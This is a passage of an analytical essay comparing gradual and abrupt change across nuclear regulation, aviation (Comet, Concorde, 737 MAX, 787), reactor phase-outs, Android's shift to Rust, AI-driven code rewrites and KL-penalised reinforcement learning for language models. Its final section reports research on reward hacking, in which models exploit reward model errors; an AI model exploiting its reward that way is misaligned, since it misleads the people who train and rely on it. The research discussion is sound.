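In September 2026 the NRC (2026) approved construction of the country's first small modular reactor, at Clinch River in Tennessee, after a 14-month review. The reactor is smaller than usual but still uses light water. Four high-temperature gas-cooled reactors in Texas, which received a construction permit in November, depart further from the familiar design. The permit was the first for that type in the United States in nearly 60 years, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). Both owners still need permission to operate what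 they build, so neither project yet shows how safe the new reactors will be.

A rule completed in October 2026 directly addresses the Catch-22 by letting companies use data from government demonstration reactors to support a commercial application. They must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). This resembles the search algorithm that borrowed data from similar antennas, but the rule also requires someone to check the similarity. In November the NRC also told its independent safety committee to concentrate on "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies and other important safety issues (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). This focuses expert attention on large design changes, but fewer people may notice when a supposedly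 small change is actually a large one.

Britain's Nuclear Regulatory Review concluded in November 2025 that nuclear regulation had become more burdensome than the risks justified. The government accepted all 47 recommendations in March 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), and expects to finish implementing them by the end of 2027, subject to legislation. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports an assessment by the Centre for British Progress that only 10 had made significant progress by late September 2026. The Office for Nuclear Regulation has meanwhile clarified that "relevant good practice", its usual standard of comparison, is a guide for inspectors' judgement and not a legal requirement.

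Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone argue in *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (Policy Brief, 2026) that the British reforms rest on assumption instead of evidence and play down the safety risks. Supporters of the reforms can cite long delays and enormous documents, but neither side can yet compare accident records under the old and new systems.

### Why airliners became so safe

Airliners seem to offer an encouraging precedent. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, 2024) puts the risk of death at one in 350,000 passenger boardings for 1968 to 1977 and one in 13.7 million for 2018 to 2022. At the later rate, someone who flew once a day would need about 26,000 years to reach an even chance of dying in a crash. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one per 5.8 million flights.

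Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, asked how regulators could predict such safety before an aircraft flew. In principle, they cannot do so from tests, because a critical system may have to average a billion hours between failures, and one test unit would have to run for more than 114,000 years to demonstrate that.

Engineers get round this with redundancy. If each of two parts has a one in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in 100 million, provided the failures are independent. If 1 per cent of failures have a cause that disables both parts, the chance of losing both rises about a hundredfold, to one in a million. Birds can hit two engines at once, and the tsunami at Fukushima flooded backup generators that engineers had treated as independent.

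Downer argues that regulators really rely on history. Each new airliner closely resembles earlier ones, which have flown enough for rare faults to appear. Investigators study each crash, engineers correct the design, and the correction carries over to the next aircraft. Two Comet airliners broke up in 1954 after cracks formed in their pressurised cabins, a weakness that earlier pressure tests had not revealed. Later designers avoided the sharp-cornered openings that had concentrated the stress. Manufacturers also waited decades to adopt electronic flight controls and composite materials, while air forces used both in military aircraft. Airlines still benefited from these large design changes after military crews had taken the early risks.

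Concorde, a supersonic airliner, was built without that history. It needed new wings, landing gear and materials, and only 14 entered service. It had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, or 20 per million, more than a hundred times the overall rate in 2024. One crash is little evidence, and the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.5 to 110 per million, but even 0.5 is higher than the 2024 average.

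Reactors cannot build up a safety record comparable to that of airliners. To be 95 per cent confident that a reactor design melts down less than once in 100,000 years of operation, a regulator needs about 300,000 reactor-years without a meltdown, which would take 400 identical reactors 750 years. To have the same confidence that airliners crash fatally less than once in ten million flights, a regulator needs 30 million flights without a fatal crash, or about nine months of the world's air traffic.

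The world had roughly 400 reactors in 2011, and they differed considerably. Downer cites estimates of one serious meltdown in every 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years, which for 400 reactors would mean one every three to nine years. He concludes that nobody can know how safe a reactor is in the way regulators know how safe an airliner is, and that governments should prepare more seriously for accidents.

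Standard designs could narrow the gap. France built most of its reactors in a few large series, so a lesson from one plant often applied to many others. But a shared fault can also affect many plants. In 2022 the French operator shut a number of similar reactors to look for cracks in their pipes, while Europe was short of gas. Reactor operators can also learn from near misses, but don't always. Blandford and May found that all three major nuclear accidents had precursors elsewhere, and that the industry adopted lessons that improved efficiency more readily than costly protection against uncertain disasters such as floods.

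### The 737 MAX and the limits of resemblance

Boeing first certified the 737 in 1967. In 2011, under pressure from a more efficient Airbus jet, it decided to fit new engines to the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The US changed product rule generally requires an altered aircraft to meet current safety standards. It makes exceptions for parts the change does not affect and for standards that would be impractical to meet or would add little safety. The resulting 737 MAX kept many features a new design could not have had.

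Airlines wanted their existing 737 pilots to fly the 737 MAX after a short computer course, without simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if simulator training proved necessary, according to the final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020). Boeing therefore had a strong reason to make the MAX look and feel like its predecessor.

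The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS acted only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted.

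In Boeing's first version, MCAS needed two kinds of sensor reading before it acted, and could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. After test flights, Boeing extended it to lower speeds, where one kind of reading was enough, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The aircraft had two sensors for that reading, but MCAS used only one at a time. If the pilots corrected the movement and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS could act again five seconds later.

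Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation of MCAS as a familiar fault and respond within four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012. Boeing also persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight set off MCAS more than 20 times, until the pilots lost control and all 189 people aboard died. The FAA then estimated that, without a correction, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and reminded pilots of the existing procedure. On 10 March 2019 a faulty sensor also set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The crew cut power to the tail's motor, as the procedure required, but couldn't move the tail by hand at that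 speed. All 157 people aboard died, bringing the total to 346.

The MAX had made fewer than a million flights by then, so its fatal crash rate was above two per million, at least eleven times the 2024 average for all airliners. Boeing and the FAA had treated the software as a small change. It was really a large one, because the older 737's long record provided little evidence about a system that could push the nose down repeatedly based on one sensor's readings. In 2019, an international panel of regulators concluded that the FAA should assess how changes affect the whole aircraft, not only the parts a manufacturer lists as changed.

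Boydon and colleagues reasonably treat the crashes as a warning about hurried innovation, but they overlook the incentive to make an innovation look small. A rule that rewards resemblance to an earlier design can lead a manufacturer to hide differences from pilots and regulators. The MAX is weaker evidence against modifying old aircraft in general. Airbus also fitted larger engines to an existing design to make the A320neo, which has had no comparable crashes. Boeing's eventual correction was also modest. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts once per event and lets pilots overpower it, and pilots must train in a simulator.

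### A new design and its batteries

A clean-sheet aircraft would have avoided the compromises of the 737, but Boeing's most recent one, the 787, had its own problems. It entered service in 2011 and used large lithium-ion batteries to save weight. Boeing had estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. In January 2013, two batteries did so within ten days, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. One caught fire on a parked aircraft in Boston, and the other forced an emergency landing in Japan.

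The US National Transportation Safety Board found that a short circuit in one cell of the Boston battery had spread heat to the others, which Boeing's safety assessment had not allowed for. Downer would expect this sort of error, because the assessment was based on tests and models without much service experience. Regulators grounded all 50 aircraft for about three months. Boeing separated the cells better and put each battery in a steel box that vents smoke outside.

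Nobody died in either incident. The batteries gave visible warning, one aircraft was on the ground and the other could land, so the crews had a backup that the MAX pilots lacked. The 787's first fatal crash was in June 2025, when an Air India flight with 242 people aboard crashed after take-off. In their preliminary report, investigators found that the fuel supply to both engines had been cut off, and they recommended no action to other operators of the aircraft. Two aircraft are too few to establish whether new designs are safer than old ones, but the comparison shows that a manufacturer can underestimate the danger of either.

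### Sudden shutdowns in Germany and Japan

The Fukushima accident led governments to make much larger changes than installing a new valve or generator. Germany had planned since 2002 to phase out nuclear power. It extended its reactors' lives in 2010, but reversed that decision within months. It closed eight of its 17 reactors in 2011 and the last three in April 2023.

In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019), Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha trained a machine-learning model on hourly records from power plants and used it to predict how much each plant would have produced if the closed reactors had kept running. Coal plants and imports had supplied most of the missing electricity. The researchers estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year and that the phase-out's total cost was about $12 billion a year. In the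 version published in 2022, they estimated the cost at between €3 billion and €8 billion.

The range shows that the estimate depends heavily on assumptions, such as the harm from each unit of pollution and the value placed on a life. The model also treats the growth of wind and solar power as fixed. If the phase-out encouraged Germany to build more of them, the true cost was lower. Germany could also have closed coal plants before reactors, so part of the cost came from the decision to close reactors first.

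Downer's doubts about nuclear risk estimates make little difference to the result. Ten German reactors had closed by the end of 2017. At one serious accident per 3,000 reactor-years, closing ten reactors prevents one accident every 300 years. To justify a cost of €3 billion a year, that accident would have to do €900 billion of damage. The Japanese government's 2016 estimate for Fukushima was ¥21.5 trillion, about $190 billion at the time. Germany's decision looks like an overreaction even on a pessimistic view of reactor safety, unless the study greatly overstated the deaths from coal.

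In Japan, all the surviving reactors had shut by May 2012, and imported fossil fuels replaced most of their output. Electricity prices rose by up to 38 per cent, with the larger increases in regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi used these regional differences to estimate how much people cut their electricity use and how many more died in very cold weather as a result. In 21 cities with 28 per cent of Japan's population, they attributed at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to higher prices. They compared this with an estimated 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima.

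That comparison is closer than it looks. Fukushima prefecture's official count of deaths related to the disaster and displacement later passed 2,300, though not all resulted from the nuclear accident. The government was also urging people to save electricity, so some may have turned down their heating for that reason rather than because of the price. On the other hand, the study covers only some cities and leaves out deaths from air pollution.

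The shutdown may also have prevented another accident. Fifty reactors running for four years at the historical average risk would have about a 7 per cent chance of one. If that accident killed 2,300 people, the expected toll would be about 150 deaths, far below the 1,280 attributed to the shutdown. Japan's reactors would have had to be more than eight times as dangerous as the historical average for the shutdown to prevent more deaths than it caused. Some may have been that dangerous, since Fukushima had just exposed serious weaknesses in the country's protection against tsunamis.

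Both governments fell back on coal, gas and oil rather than an untried technology. Engineers had understood these fuels for a century, but burning them routinely kills people. A sudden return to a familiar technology can therefore do as much harm as a jump to a new one. Japan has restarted reactors more cautiously, one at a time since 2015, after reviewing each against stricter rules.

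## Replacing unsafe programming languages in Android

Programmers can often replace software piece by piece while the rest keeps running, which engineers cannot do with a reactor's coolant. Google has done this with Android, its phone operating system. Since about 2019, it has written more and more of its new code in languages that prevent a common and dangerous type of bug, and has left most of the old code in place.

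### How a memory bug happens

C and C++, the traditional languages for the low-level parts of an operating system, leave programmers to manage the computer's memory themselves. A memory-safety bug makes a program read or write memory that it should not be using at that point. Three lines of C are enough:

```
char *note = malloc(100);   // ask for 100 bytes of memory
free(note);                 // give them back
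note[0] = 'A';              // write to them anyway
```

A C compiler accepts all three lines. By the time the third line runs, another part of the program may be using the same bytes, perhaps to store a password or the location of the next instruction. An attacker who can influence what the program writes there can sometimes take over the device. In real software the three lines may be in different files, so reviewers easily miss the mistake. Another common memory bug is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a block.

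In Rust, a newer language for the same kind of work, each piece of data belongs to one variable, its owner. Rust frees the memory automatically when the owner goes out of use. Other parts of the program can borrow the data, but a borrowed reference cannot outlast the owner, and while one part can change the data, no other part can use it. The compiler checks these rules before the program runs and rejects the equivalent of the third line. Rust catches most overflows while the program runs, by stopping it before it writes past the end of a block. A crash is much less useful to an attacker than overwritten memory.

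Some tasks, such as controlling hardware or calling C code, need operations the compiler cannot check. Programmers put these in blocks marked "unsafe". Arvinte and Cornelius (2026) note in *IDEAS for TRACTOR* that Rust's guarantee holds only if neither the program nor its dependencies contain such blocks.

### Decades of patching and testing

Before changing languages, the industry spent decades making C and C++ safer. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) describes how companies first patched bugs as people reported them, then added defences that make bugs harder to exploit. A stack canary, for example, is a value that an overflow is likely to overwrite, so a program can detect the damage by checking it. These defences often slow programs down, and attackers keep finding ways round them.

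Companies then began looking for bugs before attackers did, largely by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs. By October 2024, Google (2024) had helped find over 8,800 vulnerabilities in 850 open-source projects this way. A month later, Google (2024) reported 26 more that AI-written tests had found in heavily fuzzed projects. One of them, in the encryption library OpenSSL, had probably been there for two decades. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared two tools that Google runs on Chrome's JavaScript engine. Over six months, an AI system found 45 vulnerabilities and a fuzzer found 37, with only a 25 per cent overlap. Fuzzing had missed many bugs, even in a program that engineers had tested for years.

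Google also added safety checks to the standard C++ data structures. According to a Google post quoted in Slashdot's *What Happened After Google Retrofitted Memory Safety Onto Its C++ Codebase?*, the checks removed a significant class of bugs and slowed programs surprisingly little, but they could not make C++ fully memory-safe. All this work made products safer, yet memory bugs still accounted for about 70 per cent of serious vulnerabilities across the industry.

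### New code in Rust, old code left alone

Google (2022) wrote that it aimed to move new development to memory-safe languages over time, not to convert existing C and C++ code. In Android 13, released that year, about 21 per cent of new low-level code was in Rust.

Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and 85 in 2022, according to ThreatDown. In September 2024 Google projected 36 for that year, and The Hacker News (2025) later reported fewer than 50. Memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 76 per cent of all Android vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that the share had dropped below 20 per cent in 2025.

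The share is an imperfect measure of progress on memory bugs, because it also depends on how many other vulnerabilities people find. If the 223 memory bugs in 2019 were 76 per cent of the total and the 36 in 2024 were 24 per cent, other vulnerabilities rose from about 70 to about 114, which partly explains why the share fell. The fall in the number of memory bugs, about 84 per cent on Google's projection, is better evidence of progress.

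Vander Stoep also compared the languages' vulnerability rates. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million historically for C and C++. A rate based on a single bug is very uncertain, but even the top of a 95 per cent confidence interval is only about 1.1 per million. The newness of the Rust code can't explain the gap either. Android already had 1.5 million lines of it in 2022, which would have contained about 1,500 vulnerabilities at the historical C and C++ rate, and many of them should have surfaced by late 2025.

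Rust also made development faster. Engineers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones, and Rust changes spent about 25 per cent less time in review. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of developers. But teams choose which jobs to do in Rust, so some of the difference may be because those jobs were easier.

### Why vulnerabilities fell while old code stayed

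Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. Vulnerabilities fell anyway because most of them are in code that programmers have recently written or changed. Once code has been in use for a while, people have found and fixed many of its bugs. Google cites a 2022 study by Alexopoulos and colleagues of how long vulnerabilities last in open-source software, which found this pattern. If the average lifetime is λ years, the proportion of the original bugs left after *t* years is

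*e*^(−*t*/λ).

Google's simulation uses an average vulnerability lifetime of 2.5 years, so code that is five years old has 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. With the longer lifetimes in the open-source study, the factor is 3.4.

Suppose an operating system contains 1,000 hidden memory bugs, each of which lasts an average of 2.5 years before someone finds it. People find 400 a year, and new C++ code adds another 400, so the total stays the same. The company then switches all new code to a language that adds no memory bugs.

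| Years after the switch | Bugs still hidden | Bugs found that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 670 | 330 |
| 2 | 449 | 221 |
| 3 | 301 | 148 |
| 4 | 202 | 99 |
| 5 | 135 | 67 |

Programmers need to change the old code only to fix reported bugs. Rewriting it would help less than the switch did, because five-year-old C++ has about a seventh as many bugs per line as new C++.

The decay formula describes bugs that people eventually find. Old code may look safer than it is if fewer people examine it, as the OpenSSL bug suggests. AI tools that make old code easier to search could expose many such bugs, to attackers as well as defenders. That would strengthen the case for replacing old code too.

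### How much of the fall was due to new languages

The same formula suggests that the change of language was not the only cause. If 223 vulnerabilities a year was a steady rate, and Google had stopped writing unsafe code in 2019, about 30 would have been left in 2024. Google projected 36, even though nearly four-fifths of the new low-level code in Android 13 was still in C or C++. Either bugs were disappearing faster than in the formula, or the remaining C and C++ was getting safer. Google acknowledges that its results were better than its simulation, possibly because it was also improving the unsafe code.

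These other defences probably cannot explain the whole fall either. Google also fuzzed and hardened Chrome, but Chromium, the open-source project behind it, was only starting to change languages in 2024. ThreatDown reports that memory bugs still made up 70 per cent of Chromium's serious security bugs. The comparison is rough because browsers and operating systems face different attacks. The evidence that Rust code has far fewer memory bugs per line is strong, but how much Rust contributed to Android's overall improvement is much less certain.

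Old defences also protect against mistakes in Rust. About 4 per cent of Android's Rust code, some 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. At the historical C and C++ rate, those lines would have contained about 200 vulnerabilities. Google found one, an overflow in the image library CrabbyAVIF. Android's memory allocator, Scudo, surrounds large allocations with memory that no program may touch, so the overflow caused a crash that attackers could not exploit. Google fixed the bug before any public release.

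Even Rust code with no unsafe blocks relies on libraries that have them. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) reported memory-safety bugs in Rust's core and standard libraries, including some that safe code could trigger. An AI-assisted audit published by Openwall (2026) confirmed 63 bugs in Rust software, including two in Chromium's image-processing code. Rust also does not prevent the many security bugs that are unrelated to memory.

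### Netscape and the case against total rewrites

Programmers who advise against rewriting a whole program usually cite Netscape, whose browser dominated the early web. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) quotes the software developer Joel Spolsky, who in 2000 called Netscape's decision to rewrite its browser from scratch "the single worst strategic mistake that any software company can make".

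Netscape went more than three years without a major new version and lost most of its users. But Microsoft was also giving away a rival browser with Windows, and there is no similar company that kept its old code to compare Netscape with. The case shows that a rewrite can leave a company with little to sell for years, but not that the rewrite destroyed Netscape. The new code later became the basis of the Firefox browser, whose developer, Mozilla, sponsored Rust's early development.

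A rewrite also has a drawback that is easier to document, which is that programmers cannot fix or improve the version people are using while they rebuild what already works. Google, which summed up its approach as "Interoperability is the new rewrite", avoided this by building ways for Rust and C++ to work together.

### What AI has changed

By 2026 AI had made rewriting much cheaper. Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a browser, was 535,496 lines of Zig, another language that leaves memory management to programmers. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude translated all of it into Rust in 11 days, for about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner, Bun's creator, estimates that three engineers would have needed a year, during which they could not have fixed bugs or added features. He chose to translate everything at once because a gradual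 change would have needed a lot of temporary code.

Bun belongs to Anthropic, so Sumner had an interest in the result. He reports that the new version fixed 128 bugs but also introduced 19 known ones, which his team has since corrected. Most of the new bugs came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, the released Rust version omitted a check that ran in every Zig build, along with a necessary step inside that check.

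Sumner could attempt this jump because Bun already had more than a million automated checks, written in a different language from the program. Without them, it would have been much harder to tell whether the new version worked. Smith (2026), in *Anthropic’s Rust Rewrite Shows Where the Real Work in AI-Driven Migrations Lives*, makes the same point about a different program, arguing that producing code is becoming easier than proving that it works. Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTrans*, found that some kinds of vulnerability in C remained after translation into Rust, though they tested older models such as GPT-4o.

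Google has begun replacing old code as well. 何 (2026), in *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞*, reports that Google engineers used the AI model Gemini to translate giflib, an image library of about 3,000 lines of C, into Rust. They compared the two versions on more than 30 million real GIF files and ran 200 million fuzzing trials over six days. The trials exposed two flaws in the C version, one of them an out-of-bounds write that an earlier patch had introduced. When outside researchers later reported the out-of-bounds write, Google's systems were already running the Rust version.

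The engineers then removed the sandbox that had isolated image decoding from the rest of the system, which reduced delays. This also removed a backup defense that could have limited the damage from a mistake in the new code, much as Scudo had done with a mistake in CrabbyAVIF.

Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto's reaction to Bun: "Programming languages used to be LOCK IN, and they're increasingly not so." In the inequality given earlier, the cost of changing over, *C*, has fallen sharply, so some jumps that once cost too much are now worth making.

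### What side-by-side replacement needs

Google could take small steps because old and new code can run together across a defined interface, which is a fixed list of functions and the data each one takes and returns. Google's version of giflib kept the C library's interface, so other programs could use it without changing. Engineers can put a new part behind the same interface, feed identical inputs to both versions, and go back to the old one if the results differ. Runtime Verification made this kind of comparison for part of the Linux kernel. The system keeps working after each replacement, so engineers avoid the barrier of a total rewrite.

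Whether a stay-close rule permits this depends on how it defines closeness. Android could not have adopted Rust under a rule that required new code to be in a familiar language, but it could have under a rule that required each new part to behave like the old one at its interface.

The interface between Rust and C can also be a weak point, because calls between them need unsafe code. The giflib engineers had to correct Gemini's work there in particular. C code can overwrite memory belonging to Rust code in the same program, so new Rust parts are not fully protected while old C parts remain.

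Other systems have no suitable interface. Sweden could not let some drivers keep left while others kept right. A language model's developer can replace a filter that screens the model's answers, but the model's behaviour is spread across billions of numbers that training adjusts together. Engineers cannot yet replace just the part that makes it sycophantic.

Side-by-side tests also need an agreed correct result. The Rust version of giflib was supposed to produce the same images as the C version, so any difference pointed to a fault in one of them. A redesign that is meant to behave differently will fail that comparison even when it works, so engineers need another way to tell whether it is safer.

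## Training AI models to stay close to a reference model

Developers usually correct a language model's behaviour by training the whole model further. Many add a penalty for departing from an earlier version, called the reference model. The new model can still depart from it if doing so earns enough reward to outweigh the penalty. The penalty prevents some serious failures, but it can also limit how much a model improves, and some developers have stopped using it.

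### How the penalty works

A developer first trains a model to predict text (pretraining), then usually trains it on examples of good answers. The result often serves as the reference model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answers instead.

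Reward models make mistakes, and a language model can learn to exploit them. For this reason, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers typically add a penalty, so that training maximises

expected reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model).

KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. For each answer, we take the logarithm of the new model's probability divided by the reference model's. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over the answers the new model gives. It is zero if the two models' probabilities match for every answer, and it grows as the new model more often gives answers that the reference model rarely gives. The number β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence.

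*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible solution in a few lines. The solution multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the reference model gives a certain answer one time in a million, and that answer earns a reward 1 higher than all the others.

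| β | Multiplier, exp(1/β) | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | about 7 in a million |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | about 2.2 per cent |
| 0.05 | 485 million | about 99.8 per cent |

Suppose the reference model gives an answer with a probability of one in a million, and that answer earns 1 more reward than any other. Halving β, the weight on the KL divergence penalty, from 0.1 to 0.05 turns the answer from rare to near-certain. Making it certain adds 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million, to the KL divergence. The resulting penalty is 1.38 at β = 0.1, which exceeds the extra reward, but only 0.69 at β = 0.05. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward.

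### What the penalty treats as close

The KL penalty for making an answer more likely depends on how rare the answer was under the reference model, not on what it does. If the reference model gives a harmless joke and a dangerous instruction one time in a million each, making them equally common incurs the same penalty for each. SafeOpt certifies a new setting from the measured safety of its neighbours, but the KL penalty involves no measurement of safety. Unsafe settings can also stop SafeOpt from reaching safe ones beyond them, whereas a model trained with a KL penalty can shift probability directly from one good answer to another.

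Small changes in probability can greatly alter a model's behaviour. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a model with 4 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning had raised its success rate on 120 competition mathematics problems from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. They let the original model write the answers but substituted the trained model's choice of token (a word or piece of a word) wherever the two models' first choices differed. This replaced only about 4 per cent of the tokens, but it recovered 90.5 per cent of the improvement and nearly doubled the length of the answers. Just forcing the original model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35 per cent of the improvement.

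Those changes were improvements, but a harmful change could be just as small. Gao, Schulman and Hilton point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that a tiny, targeted change could substantially alter a model's behaviour within a small KL budget.

### Whether the anchor limits what training can find

The formula gives the ideal result of training, but a real model learns only from the answers it happens to write. With eight answers per attempt, it would need about 125,000 attempts at a question to produce a one-in-a-million answer once on average. Until then, it may learn nothing from the question. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a common training method scores each answer against the average of its group. If every answer fails, they all score the same, and the model has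 nothing to learn from. This happens with or without a KL penalty.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such training lets models solve problems they could not solve before. Each model made many attempts at a problem, which counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. Trained models did better on a single attempt, but their original versions overtook them when the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems in 128 attempts before the training than after it. During another training run, success on the first attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts fell.

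The penalty cannot have caused that fall, because Yue and colleagues had removed it from the run. When they added a small penalty, first-attempt success stayed about the same but success within 128 attempts was much lower, so in that test the penalty made an existing limitation worse.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) objects that allowing many attempts rewards guessing. If the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 256 random guesses have about a 23 per cent chance of including the right one. Guessing probably does not explain the whole result, since Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in coding, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. They also read the original model's reasoning on 25 hard school-mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

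More recent evidence is mixed. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models of up to 32 billion parameters with the models they started from. Training mostly helped them finish within the length limit and answer more reliably. Newly solvable problems, minus those that were no longer solvable, added at most 2.1 percentage points to the score. But *AuXSpec* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning clearly expanded the range of problems solvable by a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications for programs. Within 256 attempts, 33 problems were solvable only after reinforcement learning and one only before it. The gap was still narrowing as the number of attempts grew, so the earlier model may have been able to solve some of those 33 with more attempts.

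In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues gave a model worked solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what it could solve, then continued with reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, this raised the share of problems solvable in 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Much like the data that engineers borrowed from similar antennas, the worked solutions helped the search get to a region it would rarely have reached alone.

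Keeping a model close to the original can also preserve good answers that training would otherwise remove. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, found that ordinary training made the model lose correct answers that the original gave only rarely. Keeping the model close to the original on only those questions preserved the answers. Yue and colleagues penalized differences from the original on every question, which may be why their penalty did not help.

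### Moving the reference

As training continues, the penalty for moving away from the reference model can outweigh the reward for further improvement. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), standard training stalls for this reason after a few hundred steps. ProRL, a training recipe from 2025, avoids this by periodically replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained.

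This creates a chain like the chains of predicates for medical devices. The model can stay close to its reference in every round and still end up arbitrarily far from where it began. At β = 0.5, each round of training multiplies the odds of the one-in-a-million answer by 7.4, so its probability is 2.2 per cent after five rounds and 99.8 per cent after ten. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) shows that *k* rounds at a given β have the same ideal result as a single round at β/*k*.

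In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA used resets of the reference model to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 16,000 hours of processor time. They kept a tiny penalty for moving away from the reference (β = 0.0001) because it made training more stable. The model's score on a coding test dropped sharply when they extended the first run, but its scores improved again after they reset the reference and continued with the same settings. By the end, the model had gained 14.7 per cent on mathematics and 54.8 per cent on logic puzzles. The researchers also changed the data, the rewards and the length limit along the way, so the resets account for only part of the gains. Some of the gain on puzzles came from learning to put answers in the required format.

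Ackermann and colleagues found that resets can do better than a weaker penalty, even though both have the same ideal result. They trained models to summarise online posts and used a separate, stronger reward model to compare the summaries with reference summaries. A 1-billion-parameter model won 62.2 per cent of comparisons when trained with a fixed reference model and 78.1 per cent when trained with resets. A 1.5-billion-parameter model from another family gained nothing from resets. The researchers think that long training between resets lets a model settle where the reward model is more accurate before it moves again. If so, pausing between small steps has a benefit that a single, looser rule lacks.

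### What the penalty protects against

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a model pursues a faulty reward too far. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, so that they always knew the "true" score, and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then trained a language model to please one of the imitations. At first both scores rose. Later the true score fell while the imitation's score kept rising, an effect called over-optimisation. The true score roughly followed

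*d*(*a* − *b* log *d*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. By this formula, the whole gain has disappeared at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks. A developer who sees only the imitation's score cannot tell when the model has passed the peak.

Penalizing a model for moving away from the reference model limits how far it goes, but Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance from the reference model, the true score was no better with the penalty than without it, though they caution that other settings might give a different result. Larger reward models and more comparison data raised the true score.

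Large errors in the reward can also overwhelm the penalty. At β = 0.5, a one-in-a-million answer stays rare if its reward is 1 higher than the rest. If an error in the reward model widens that gap to 10, the answer's probability rises to 99.8 per cent. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) concludes that KL penalties do not mitigate heavy-tailed reward errors, where extreme values are relatively common.

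The penalty's usefulness depends largely on how easily a model can exploit the reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained small models on school mathematics, with either a program or another AI model judging the answers.

| Correct answers on new problems | Program as judge, 0.5 billion parameters | AI judge, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 1.9% |
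| KL penalty | 44.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 67.8% |

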